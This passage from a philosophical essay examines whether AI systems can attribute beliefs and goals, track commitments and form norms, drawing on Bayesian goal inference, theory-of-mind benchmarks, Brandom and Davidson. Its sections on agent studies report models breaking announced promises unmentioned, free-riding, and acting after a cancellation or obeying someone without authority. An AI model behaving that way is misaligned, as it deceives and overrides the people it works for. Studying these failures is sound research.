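P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we rescale the results for the different goals to add up to 1. People don't always take the best route, and the model allows for this by making worse actions less likely without ruling them out:

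P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action, given the goal)

The number β (beta) measures how reliably someone chooses the better action. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best action.

Suppose Nadia steps out of a lift into a corridor with a café at the left end and the street door at the right. She is equally likely to want coffee or to be leaving. If she wants coffee, a step left is worth 1 more to her than a step right, and if she is leaving, it is worth 1 less. With β = 2, the probability that she steps left is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, if she wants coffee, and about 0.12 if she is leaving. After she steps left, the probability that she wants coffee is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. After a second step left, it is 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98.

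We can also use the same figures to predict Nadia's second step. Given her first step, the probability that her next one will be to the left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. This is lower than 0.88 because she might be leaving after all.

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed sixteen participants animations of a dot moving through a maze, and told them it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. The animation paused at various points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the shortest routes to two of the goals were almost the same until the alien had passed a wall. Participants were unsure between the two until then, but needed only one more step to decide. The model that best matched their ratings in this experiment had β set to 2 and allowed the alien to change its goal on the way. It matched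 the ratings better than a rule based only on the alien's latest move.

These programs attribute goals but not beliefs, because Baker and colleagues assumed the alien could see the whole maze and was never wrong about it. To explain why Nadia is heading for a café that closed an hour ago, a program would also have to infer what she has and hasn't seen. Baker and colleagues sketch such an extension. Inferring beliefs as well as goals is harder, because Nadia might want coffee and think the café is open, or know it is closed and be meeting a friend outside.

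### Goals that fit any behaviour

The 0.88 depends on assuming that Nadia tends to do what serves her goals. If she tends to do the opposite, so that β is −2, her step to the left makes it 88 per cent likely that she is leaving. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because an observer who makes either assumption will only become more confident in their conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is very short, because one can always choose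 a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces the behaviour.

The result resembles Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, but it doesn't depend on the observer having seen too few examples. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she knows what the person would do in every possible situation, yet she still can't tell what the person wants, because she doesn't know when the person is making a mistake. The ticket-taker's behaviour raised the same difficulty.

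The simplest explanation of Nadia's movements may not be the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. On this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that Nadia wants nothing and moves as she does anyway. Another is that she wants to make exactly the movements she makes, and is therefore perfectly rational. Even if we had the sensible explanation, we could reverse all her desires and suppose that she acts against them. This would predict the same movements, and the program would be hardly any longer.

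Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the useless ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. (The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the single symbol 0.)

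People nevertheless often agree about what somebody wants and when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which they could not have learned from observation alone. The result, like the gerrymandering objection, therefore counts no more against machines than against people. A programmer who sets β to 2 gives the machine one such assumption. A language model can pick up many more from sentences in which people interpret one another, such as "She must have forgotten her keys".

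### False beliefs in language models

Psychologists usually test whether children can attribute beliefs by telling them about someone who is mistaken, because what that person believes then differs from what is true. In a well-known story, Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, and somebody moves it to a green one. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief will say that he'll look in the blue cupboard.

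Language models were probably trained on many versions of this story. The psychologist Michal Kosinski therefore had an assistant write forty new ones, and GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The same review describes how another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, made the earlier GPT-3.5 fail by changing the stories slightly. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the model failed to recognise that this changed what the person would believe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the best models match people on many such tests but that changes in format still easily make them fail.

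Some failures show what a model is responding to. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested two families of open models at many stages of training. Before they were trained to follow instructions, only two of the models did better than chance on stories about false beliefs, and only when the last sentence used a word such as "thinks". Those two did worse than chance when the story ended with a character looking for a book and didn't mention what he thought.

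The word "thinks" also caused mistakes. Even when Dave had watched someone move the book, the prompt "Dave thinks the book is in the" made the models more likely to name the old place. This may be because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs they doubt. Rivière and colleagues also asked about the person who had moved the book and so always knew where it was. The most successful model's answers about this person varied with whether Dave knew, so Dave's ignorance affected the beliefs it attributed to someone else.

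Other tests ask about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these questions can be much easier than they sound. If all four people watched together as somebody moved the cake for the last time, the answer is simply where it went. A question tests four layers of belief only if a different event determines each layer (what Amy thinks, what she thinks Ben thinks, and so on). Only 2.5 per cent of the four-layer questions in Hi-ToM, an existing test, met this condition. In 85 per cent of the four-layer questions, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer layers.

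You et al. wrote 1,000 questions, 200 at each depth, in which each layer depends on a different event. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

| Model | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
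| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

The low scores at four and five layers are weak evidence about whether machines can be interpreters, because people did badly too. In a small pilot, participants who couldn't reread the stories got a third of the questions right overall and about 9 per cent at four and five layers. The results in the first column are more worrying, because Claude Opus 5.5 got about three in ten questions wrong when it only had to say what one character believed, although some of the stories involved deception or information that arrived late.

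In another experiment, You and colleagues had each model list who had access to each piece of information in a story and who knew about that access. An ordinary program then used the list to answer the questions. Average accuracy on the stories written as narratives was 76.6 per cent, up from about 55 per cent when the models reasoned step by step, and GPT-6 Sol got 90 per cent of the five-layer questions right. This suggests that the models were better at recording what each character knew than at using those records to answer questions. A person who uses a notebook to follow a complicated quarrel is still interpreting the people involved, so using a program doesn't disqualify the combined system as an interpreter.

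### Reading a network's internal states

A model might answer questions about Maxi correctly just by associating words, so researchers have also looked inside networks for a separate record of his belief. One method uses probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues used probes on two fairly small models. The probes could read what the character believed and, separately, what was true in the story.

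A probe can find information that the network never uses. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) therefore changed a network's activity to see what happened to its answers. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup itself.

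The researchers found that part of the model's activity represented the colour. When they replaced it with the corresponding part from a text about another colour, the model answered with that other colour. This happened whether the question was about Anna's belief or about the cup, so that part didn't represent whether a colour was believed or real. A different part of the activity, at the end of the question, determined which of the two colours the model gave. By changing it, the researchers could make the model answer a question about Anna's belief with the cup's real colour.

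This is a simple way of keeping two records in the same format, with a mechanism for choosing which to read. The models had about seven billion parameters, and most of the texts were about colours, so we don't know how far the finding extends. Steele and colleagues also take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs. More importantly, "reality" here is only what the text states, so the model doesn't have to accept anything about the cup, just as someone reading a novel doesn't have to accept that its events took place.

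Machines can also describe the internal states of other networks. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons, the simple units that make up a network, in the older model GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 how active a neuron was at each point in some passages, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to, such as "references to horses". GPT-4 then used only this description to estimate how active the neuron would be at each point in a text. The description's score was the correlation between these estimates and the real activity, which was close to 1 if the two rose and fell together and close to 0 if the description didn't help. Most descriptions scored badly, but more than 1,000 of about 300,000 scored at least 0.8.

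Such a score is based on successful prediction, as Dennett's stance is, and likewise allows rival interpretations. If horses are the only animals in the test passages, "references to horses" and "references to animals" will score equally well. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to represent horses. To test that, researchers would have to change the neuron's activity, much as Steele and colleagues did with colours.

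Even a perfect description of what a neuron responds to would not amount to attributing a belief to the network. If GPT-4 is right that a neuron responds to references to horses, the network still may not believe anything about horses. The description specifies when the neuron is active, but to attribute a belief we would also need to know what follows from that activity.

### Labelling and describing

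Brandom's essay *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, reprinted in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning* (2016), distinguishes labelling things from describing them. He imagines someone with a wand that lights up whenever she points it at something "grivey". She finds that cats and doorknobs are grivey, but dogs and window blinds are not. She can apply the word without error, but she has no idea what she has found out about cats, because nothing follows from something's being grivey.

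For Brandom, description is "classification with consequences". Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are mere labels to someone who doesn't know what they are for. Once she learns that the owner wants to throw out the boxes with red stickers and keep those with green ones, the stickers describe the boxes to her. This distinction applies whether the ability to use a label is innate or learned, and no matter how complicated the features it picks out. So a network that learned to detect false beliefs in any story, however subtle, would still only be labelling people as mistaken if it could draw no conclusions from the label.

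*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* by Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) describes a model that comes close to this. Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.4 per cent of the time about whether characters in simple stories had the relevant knowledge or beliefs, but only 28.9 per cent of the time about which of two things a character would do next, which is worse than guessing. This is like answering that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour, then predicting that she will complain about it before she opens the carton.

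Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score on behaviour to 63.2 per cent. This suggests that the model could draw some of the right conclusions but often didn't without the reminder. Saxena and colleagues tested only three small models, and the difference between recognising a state of mind and applying it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on these stories. On two of their other tests, the difference was much smaller and sometimes reversed.

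By this standard, the program that watched Nadia does a little more than label her, because it infers from her probable goal that she will probably step left again. But it can't infer that she would be disappointed to find the café closed, or that a friend who wanted to see her should wait there. The more of these inferences a system can make, the closer it comes to describing people, and language models can make a great many.

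Brandom also draws a distinction that matters for interpreters, between what follows from a claim and what follows from someone's making it. Suppose John says that the traffic light is red. If he is right, the light is working and cars facing it should stop. We can also infer from the fact that he said it that he can see the light and believes it is red, neither of which follows from the light's being red.

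To distinguish the content of a claim from the act of making it, Brandom puts the claim into an "if" sentence, where nobody is asserting it. "If the light is red, then the light is red" is trivially true. "If John believes that the light is red, then the light is red" is true only if John is reliable about the light. Brandom thinks that anyone who can use "if" in this way can make this distinction, and he asks what a computer would have to do to show that it can. Language models easily write sentences like these. It would be better evidence if a model that was told the light was green stopped predicting that the cars would wait but still predicted that John, who believes it is red, would stop.

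### Interpreting without a dictionary

In all these tests, the interpreter already understands the language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson considered an interpreter who knows neither the speaker's language nor what the speaker thinks, and has no dictionary or translator. She can find out only which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Suppose Marie usually holds "Il pleut" true when, and only when, it is raining near her. The interpreter might then propose that the sentence is true, when Marie says it, if and only if it is raining near her at the time. The interpreter needs a theory that yields a statement like this for every sentence in Marie's language.

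Which sentences Marie holds true depends both on what they mean and on what she believes, so it is difficult to work out either one. If she says "Il pleut" while a gardener is hosing the window, the sentence may mean that water is falling, or she may have mistaken the hose for rain. Davidson's interpreter makes progress by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Brandom explains that, for Davidson, we can't make sense of a creature as having beliefs at all unless we take most of them to be true.

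Armstrong and Mindermann faced a problem of the same form. A person's behaviour depends on her goals and on how rationally she pursues them, and observing the behaviour doesn't show how much of it to attribute to each. Charity plays the same part in Davidson's account as normative assumptions do in theirs. Charity is a substantial requirement for a machine, because an interpreter that assumes Marie is right about most things needs its own view of how things are.

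A language model doesn't have to interpret French from nothing, since its training text contains translations and dictionaries, but neither do most people who talk to Marie. A better test of interpretation is how the model responds when someone uses a word in an unexpected way. Suppose a new colleague keeps writing that the server is "down" when it is only slow. He may use "down" to include being slow, or he may believe each time that the server has stopped. If he restarts it whenever he says this, he is probably mistaken about the server, but if he waits for pages to load, he probably uses the word differently. A system that could find and use this kind of evidence would be attributing meanings and beliefs together, as Davidson's interpreter does.

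The machine that describes neurons is closer to Davidson's starting point in one way, because nobody has a dictionary for a neuron. But a neuron doesn't hold sentences true, so the principle of charity doesn't apply to it.

### A test with two sets of books

On Brandom's account, an interpreter has to separate what a speaker acknowledges, what she is committed to whether or not she acknowledges it, and what the interpreter accepts. We could test whether a machine does this by giving it a job in which confusing the three would lead to a mistake. Suppose an AI assistant helps run a clinic's storeroom. Leila, the manager, messages it to say that the parcel on the top shelf can wait until Monday. The assistant checks the delivery records and finds that the parcel contains vaccines that will spoil by Sunday if they stay out of the fridge. Leila hasn't seen the records.

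| Claim | Does Leila acknowledge it? | Is she committed to it? | Should the assistant accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel on the top shelf can wait until Monday. | Yes, she said so. | Yes. | No. |
| The parcel on the top shelf can wait until Saturday evening. | She has not said so. | Yes, because Saturday is before Monday. | It depends on how quickly the vaccines spoil. |
| The vaccine delivery can wait until Monday. | No, she doesn't know which parcel it is. | Yes, because the parcel is the vaccine delivery. | No. |
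| The vaccine delivery will spoil by Sunday. | No. | No. | Yes. |

The assistant should then act on these differences. It should expect Leila to leave the parcel where it is, so it should have somebody put it in the fridge. It should tell her that the parcel contains vaccines, since she already knows that vaccines spoil. If the pharmacist asks whether Leila thinks the vaccine delivery can wait, the assistant should explain that she doesn't know it has arrived. A system that filled in the table correctly but left the vaccines on the shelf would fail, as would one that moved them but told the pharmacist that Leila had been careless.

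To rule out shortcuts, the experimenters would change one thing at a time. If the records showed that the vaccines were on the bottom shelf, Leila would no longer be committed to the third claim, even though her message was the same. If she had signed for the vaccines herself and recognised the parcel, the assistant could no longer explain her message by saying she didn't know what the parcel contained, and should ask what she meant. The experimenters would also vary whether the questions used "thinks", because Rivière and colleagues found that this word alone could change the answer. Some records should be out of date, so that the assistant had to decide what to accept rather than rely on a sentence beginning "In reality". People should do the same tasks, since they may also mix up the columns.

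Steele and colleagues' experiment covers part of this by separating what Anna believes from the real colour of the cup. It has no case like the third row of the table, in which a speaker is committed to something because of a fact she doesn't know. The stories in You and colleagues' study are more complicated, but the questions are also about what the characters believe, not what they are committed to. Saxena and colleagues tested whether a model could use a belief to predict behaviour, but the model didn't have to do anything in response.

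An assistant might pass all of this by being good at predicting Leila, without holding her to anything she said. The experimenters could test for this by continuing the story. On Tuesday, Leila writes that the parcel on the middle shelf can wait as well, and that the key to the fridge is in her desk. She made her earlier claim without checking what was in the parcel, so the assistant should check this one against the records before relying on it, but it has no reason to doubt what she says about the key.

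## Whether a community of machines could set its own norms

When the clinic's assistant checks Leila's next message before relying on it, it applies a standard that people set. They decided that a manager ought to find out what is in a parcel before saying it can wait. Brandom holds that only communities can have original intentionality, so on his view a group of assistants might set its own standards, but a single assistant could not, however capable it was.

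### What the group would have to do

Suppose six agents share a server, and each posts a notice before restarting it so that the others can save their work. Posting notices is only a habit until the agents treat restarting without notice as a mistake. They might do so by refusing the offender's next request to use the server. Saving their work more often when that agent was around wouldn't be enough, because people also take precautions against storms without thinking storms do anything wrong.

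The refusals have to be open to criticism too. If one agent turns away another that did post a notice, the rest should treat the refusal as the mistake. Otherwise the norm would be whatever the harshest agent punished. The group still faces Hattiangadi's dilemma, since a finite record of refusals and complaints about them fits more than one norm, but human groups face it too.

The agents must also allow that all of them could be wrong at once. Suppose they discover that they have all been writing the wrong server's name in their notices. If they can conclude that those notices were incorrect even though every agent accepted them at the time, then they do not treat a notice as correct just because everyone accepts it.

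### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how a convention can arise without anyone planning it (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). A program repeatedly paired two of 24 language-model agents at random, and each agent in the pair chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but its prompt didn't mention a larger group. The groups still settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

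The agents' preference for one letter developed as they played. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is consistent with having no preference. By their third game the figure was 56.3 per cent. The groups moved towards M as more agents met partners who had already succeeded with it, a shift that questioning one agent on its own would not have revealed.

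The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. With one model, a single such agent in a group of 48 could overturn the weaker of the two conventions. With another, such agents had to make up 67 per cent of the group to overturn the stronger convention.

The agents clearly converged on a convention, but nothing they did amounts to enforcing it. The program penalised both players equally for a mismatch, whichever of them had departed from the convention. In the two-letter game, a Llama 3.1 agent that failed to match in its first game switched letters 97.3 per cent of the time in its second. If it had taken its partner to be wrong, it would have had no reason to copy the partner's choice. A whole group could not be wrong about its letter either, because no letter was the right name for anything. Many human conventions begin similarly. People might start driving on the right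 only to avoid collisions, but driving on the right becomes a norm when they blame a driver for being on the left.

### Punishment, exclusion and promises

Agents might behave alike because they imitate one another, because it benefits them, or because they think they are following a rule. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to separate these explanations by asking agents what others usually do and what one ought to do. Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, an agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The program increased the pot by 60 per cent and shared it equally among the four. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 16 tokens. But an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each one it put in, so it always ended up with more by keeping its tokens.

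Over the rounds, the agents came to agree more about what was typical and, to a lesser extent, about what was acceptable. An agent that had given less than it considered acceptable tended to give more next time. Other things being equal, a gap of five tokens led to an increase of about one. Giving less than it considered typical had a slightly weaker effect.

This is better evidence of a norm than uniform behaviour would be. However, the agents' answers were included in their later prompts, and asking the questions raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens. The researchers therefore partly created the expectations they were measuring. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the four small models tested, answers about what was acceptable had no clear effect on behaviour, and the model left that question blank a quarter of the time.

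The agents also rated one another after each round. Those with poor ratings found it harder to join good groups, and the program could exclude them altogether, though it excluded fewer than 1 per cent. Muralidharan and colleagues found that this selection did little to make low contributors give more, while letting the group talk before each round did much more. The agents' judgements had consequences for other agents, unlike those in the naming game. But the researchers chose those consequences, and the design had no separate step for challenging an unfair rating.

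Agents have done worse when they could choose whom to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a similar game in which players can pay to fine another player. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens in the human study used for comparison, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among the models. The models that most often punished the wrong players already targeted the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before any player had imposed a fine.

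One could reply that these players were wrong only by human standards, and that the agents might have been enforcing a norm against standing out. We could test this by checking whether the other agents fined an agent for punishing a generous player, which would count against the suggestion, or for failing to punish one, which would count in its favour.

Enforcing a norm also has a cost. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one token to take three from another player or give one to them. The player who imposes a fine pays for it, while everyone benefits if the offender improves, so players are tempted to leave punishment to others. The paper reports that models trained to reason before answering became free-riders. They may still have had a norm, since people who evade taxes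 often know that they owe them. But a norm of contributing would need somebody in the group to object to free-riding.

Promises might seem a more direct test, because a promise specifies what the agent is committed to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models games in which players announced a move and then chose one privately. In one game, players said how many fish they would catch from a lake whose stock would collapse if they took too many. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of the scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

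However, the researchers had written the announcements themselves and told each model that it had made them. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they had actually made. They may be right, but people feel less bound by a promise someone else made in their name than by their own. More importantly for a community, each game ended after one move, and no other player could reproach the model or refuse to deal with it again. We can't tell from this whether a group of agents would hold its members to their promises.

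### Complaints on Moltbook

Agents in a larger group have complained without a researcher asking them to. In January 2026 a social network called Moltbook opened for AI agents, with people supposedly allowed only to watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a month of activity by about 148,000 agents, including more than a million posts. On 9 February, posts from a token-trading scheme made up 96 per cent of everything on the site. The researchers found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 of which were complaints. One agent objected that there were "zero actual conversations".

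Complaining about spam comes much closer to treating something as incorrect than switching from Q to M does. But on Brandom's account, someone who receives a complaint can answer it, and others can say that the complaint was unfair. Little of this kind of exchange took place on Moltbook, where about two-thirds of posts received no comments and only 2.9 per cent of interacting pairs of agents had commented on each other's posts. We also can't tell from the number of complaints whether the spammers lost any standing.

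Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 5,712 comments and found that warnings were more common under posts that told other agents to do something. They identified warnings by searching for words such as "unsafe" and "risky". This method can't distinguish criticising an agent for posting a dangerous command, which holds that agent to a norm, from advising readers not to run the command, which doesn't.

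It is also unclear who wrote the complaints. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anybody with the right access key could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Manik and Wang say their data contain nothing written by people, which is hard to maintain if people could post under agents' names.

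Agents wouldn't become a community in Brandom's sense just by exchanging a very large number of messages.

### Inherited words and standards

Even if the complaints on Moltbook all came from machines, the agents had learned the word "spam", and the practice of complaining about it, from people. Developers had probably trained them on ratings from people who favored politeness and accuracy, so an agent that objected to rudeness might only be passing on the raters' disapproval. The agents would then be like judges in a colony, who may carefully apply laws written by a parliament overseas and even reprimand one another for misapplying them.

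Children inherit their language and standards too, including the rule against lying. Their parents' praise and blame shape them much as ratings shape a model, yet we don't conclude that their words have meaning only for their parents. Grindrod's point about borrowed names also applies, since words that speakers get from others can still be their own. So inheritance doesn't by itself prevent a group of machines from having its own norms.

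A child who learns a language from her parents eventually corrects them, sometimes with their agreement, and later helps to decide how the next generation speaks. "Awful" once meant inspiring awe, and its meaning changed because people who had inherited the word began to use it differently. In the usual training procedure, by contrast, a rater marks the model's answer and the model has no opportunity to object that the mark is unfair. If a group of trained models formed standards that their developers disliked, the developers could retrain them.

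The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns who has authority now than where the standards came from. American law began largely as English law, and it became independent because American courts and legislatures could change it without British approval. A group of agents could similarly make inherited standards its own if its members kept records, corrected one another over a long period and had final authority over what counted as a mistake. The groups in these experiments lacked that independence, because researchers wrote their rules and ended the game after a fixed number of rounds.

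People can also create standards when they have inherited very little. After Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, pupils who shared no sign language developed one together. The agents that settled on M did something faintly similar, because their choice emerged from their exchanges. But researchers had supplied the two letters they chose between, and the agents' tendency to repeat whatever had worked may well have come from their training.

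A better experiment would give a group an inherited standard that turns out to be wrong. Suppose some agents catalogue photographs of birds, and they have all learned from people to label one grey bird a young swan. A record from the ring on its leg then shows that it is a goose. If the agents change the label only after a person complains, people are still setting the standard. But suppose one agent raises the problem, the others ask for evidence, and they all mark their earlier labels as mistakes. They are then treating the whole group as having been wrong. Changing the label without marking the earlier ones as mistakes would be no different from changing letters in the naming game. A critic could still say that the agents learned from people how to handle evidence, but human ornithologists also learned this from other people.

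### Mixed communities

Machines may not need a community of their own. Brandom's account requires members of a community to recognise one another, but does not require them to be made of any particular material. He thought that joining human practices would be the easier route for a computer. In a mixed community, inherited language is an advantage because the other members already know how to hold the newcomer to the words it uses.

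Joining such a community requires more than following instructions. Suppose Alice asks her team's assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it says it will. If Alice later says "Don't bother", she releases the assistant from its promise. Her colleague Bob can't release it by saying the same thing unless Alice has left the decision to him. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call the power to release a promise "standing". They tested whether six models could track standing in scripted team chats, where the same words could change what the assistant owed or leave it unchanged.

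The models made two kinds of mistake. When no written policy specified who could cancel, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promised action in 69 per cent of cases after the person who had asked for it cancelled directly, often acknowledging the cancellation and then acting anyway a few turns later. GPT-6.1 Sol never made this mistake, but it dropped the promise in 83 per cent of cases when a colleague without standing told it to. It also failed to carry out 17 per cent of the promises that nobody had cancelled. If Alice cancelled and Bob then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed Bob at least two-thirds of the time.

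Wei and colleagues found that a paragraph explaining who could cancel a request raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. They also had models keep a ledger of their promises. Adding the ledger to the paragraph raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49 to 83 per cent. Keeping such a ledger is almost literally scorekeeping, and it resembles what MacFarlane's players do with their notebooks. But people had written the rule about who could release someone from a promise, so the models were tracking a norm and not helping to set it.

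An assistant also has to be able to do what it promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines replies that depend on abilities an agent doesn't have. For example, an assistant that can't contact anyone after a conversation ends might promise Alice a reminder on Friday. Alice can hold the assistant to its promise only if there is still something on Friday that can apologise, make amends or lose her trust.

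In Wei and colleagues' tests, the assistant has obligations to people who have none to it. Mutual recognition would require obligations in both directions. Suppose Alice promises the assistant the final sales figures by noon, and Bob tells her not to bother. An assistant that kept track of Alice's commitments would still expect the figures and would not accept Bob's remark as an excuse. Alice would have to accept that the assistant could release her by saying, "That's all right, I don't need them." She might accept this only because the assistant was acting for the team, in which case her promise was really to the team. If she failed to send the figures, it would be a stronger sign of recognition for her colleagues to think she had let the assistant down.

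The team would also have to decide what to do when Alice and the assistant disagreed about what she had promised. If they always accepted Alice's version, the assistant's view would make no difference to the norm, and the assistant would be little more than a record she could overrule. Its view could matter even if it rarely won, just as a new employee may lose most arguments with her manager while her colleagues can still say she was right. The team might sometimes prefer the assistant's version only because its records were reliable, as they might trust a security camera over somebody's memory. But Alice could also ask the assistant why it thought she had promised the figures, and after hearing the answer, either of them might have to back down.

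## Whether agency requires language or social standing

Alice and her team's assistant can argue about what she promised because they share a language and her colleagues may let the assistant's answer count. A crow can't explain what it is doing and nobody holds it to account, but it seems to act for a purpose when it drops a walnut on a road, then picks it up and tries again if the shell doesn't break. If that is right, a machine might also be an agent without being an interpreter. Some philosophers would object that nothing can have beliefs, and so act for reasons, without language. Others think that being an agent partly consists in being answerable to other people.

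### Davidson's argument from error

Davidson gave the best-known argument that thought needs language. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) he took it as evident that speaking depends on thinking, since anyone who says "The candle is out" must have certain beliefs and intentions. He then argued that thinking also depends on speech:

1. To believe something is to hold it true, and what someone holds true may be false.
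2. Nothing can have a belief unless it understands that it could be mistaken, which requires the concept of belief.
3. A creature can grasp the difference between what is believed and what is so only by interpreting others, because interpreting them sometimes means treating them as wrong.
4. Interpreting others requires understanding their speech.
5. So only a creature that understands speech has beliefs.

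Davidson also held that an action is intentional only if the agent's beliefs and desires explain it. If his argument works, the crow does nothing intentionally.

Davidson supported the fourth step with the example of a dog whose master is also the president of a bank. We say the dog knows that its master is home, but we have no idea how to decide whether it knows that the president of the bank is home. He thought such distinctions make little sense without speech. Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the Brutes*, points out that a belief can be specific without being precise. Someone can believe that many people came to a meeting without having a view about how many. The dog might likewise believe something specific that no English sentence captures exactly.

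Davidson defended the second step in *Rational Animals* (1982). Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find none. To be surprised, and not merely startled, you have to notice that your earlier belief was false, which means having a belief about a belief. Davidson claimed that no creature could have a general stock of beliefs without being capable of such surprise.

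Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that whether Davidson's argument works depends on how much the concept of belief involves. If it involves recognising that somebody else has a false belief, most psychologists think children lack it until about age four. But a child of two or three who says the ball is under the bed plainly has beliefs. Some researchers think infants can recognise false beliefs in tests that don't require talking. If they are right, the ability doesn't depend on language, so Davidson's argument fails on either view of when children acquire it.

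Davidson may have meant only that a believer must have some idea that things can differ from how it takes them to be. This makes the second step easier to accept, but Roskies argues that infants have such an idea before they can speak. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Davidson could say that the infants were startled rather than surprised. A network trained to predict video would also register an error if a toy vanished, and few people would conclude that it understood what an error was.

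Davidson discusses a better example, the philosopher Donald Weiss's imaginary superdog Arthur. Arthur comes from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and never meets another creature. He can usually flatten metal by heating it, but one day he finds a shiny piece that stays hard. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson thought Weiss's description begged the question, but agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and had reflected on them.

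Arthur casts doubt on the third step, which is the weakest. Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to show that a creature could learn the difference between belief and truth only through communication, and offered an analogy instead. If you were bolted to the ground, you could tell an object's direction but often not its distance, because to find that you would need to look from two places. He thought that two creatures get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, by responding to the same object and talking to each other about it.

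Roskies objects that acting together might work as well as talking, and that each creature would already have to recognise the other as part of the world outside itself. Davidson's triangulation analogy also works against him, because someone who can move can measure the distance alone by taking a few steps and looking again. Arthur did something similar when he went back to the metal with a hotter fire.

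Davidson accepted that we explain what animals do by attributing beliefs to them, and that we often have no better method. But he denied that this shows they have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by supposing it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson said this person would be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who designed the missile, and because the missile lacks the range of behaviour we expect of a thinking creature. Dennett's survival robot was meant to show that having designers doesn't disqualify a machine from having beliefs and desires. And a language-model agent has a much wider range of behaviour than a missile.

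Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as claiming only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. On that reading, the crow may have beliefs. Davidson's argument doesn't settle much about language models on either reading. He took linguistic communication to be enough for thought, but he also said that understanding a speaker requires being able to think of the same things she does. We would have to know whether a model can do this before we could say it has language in his sense.

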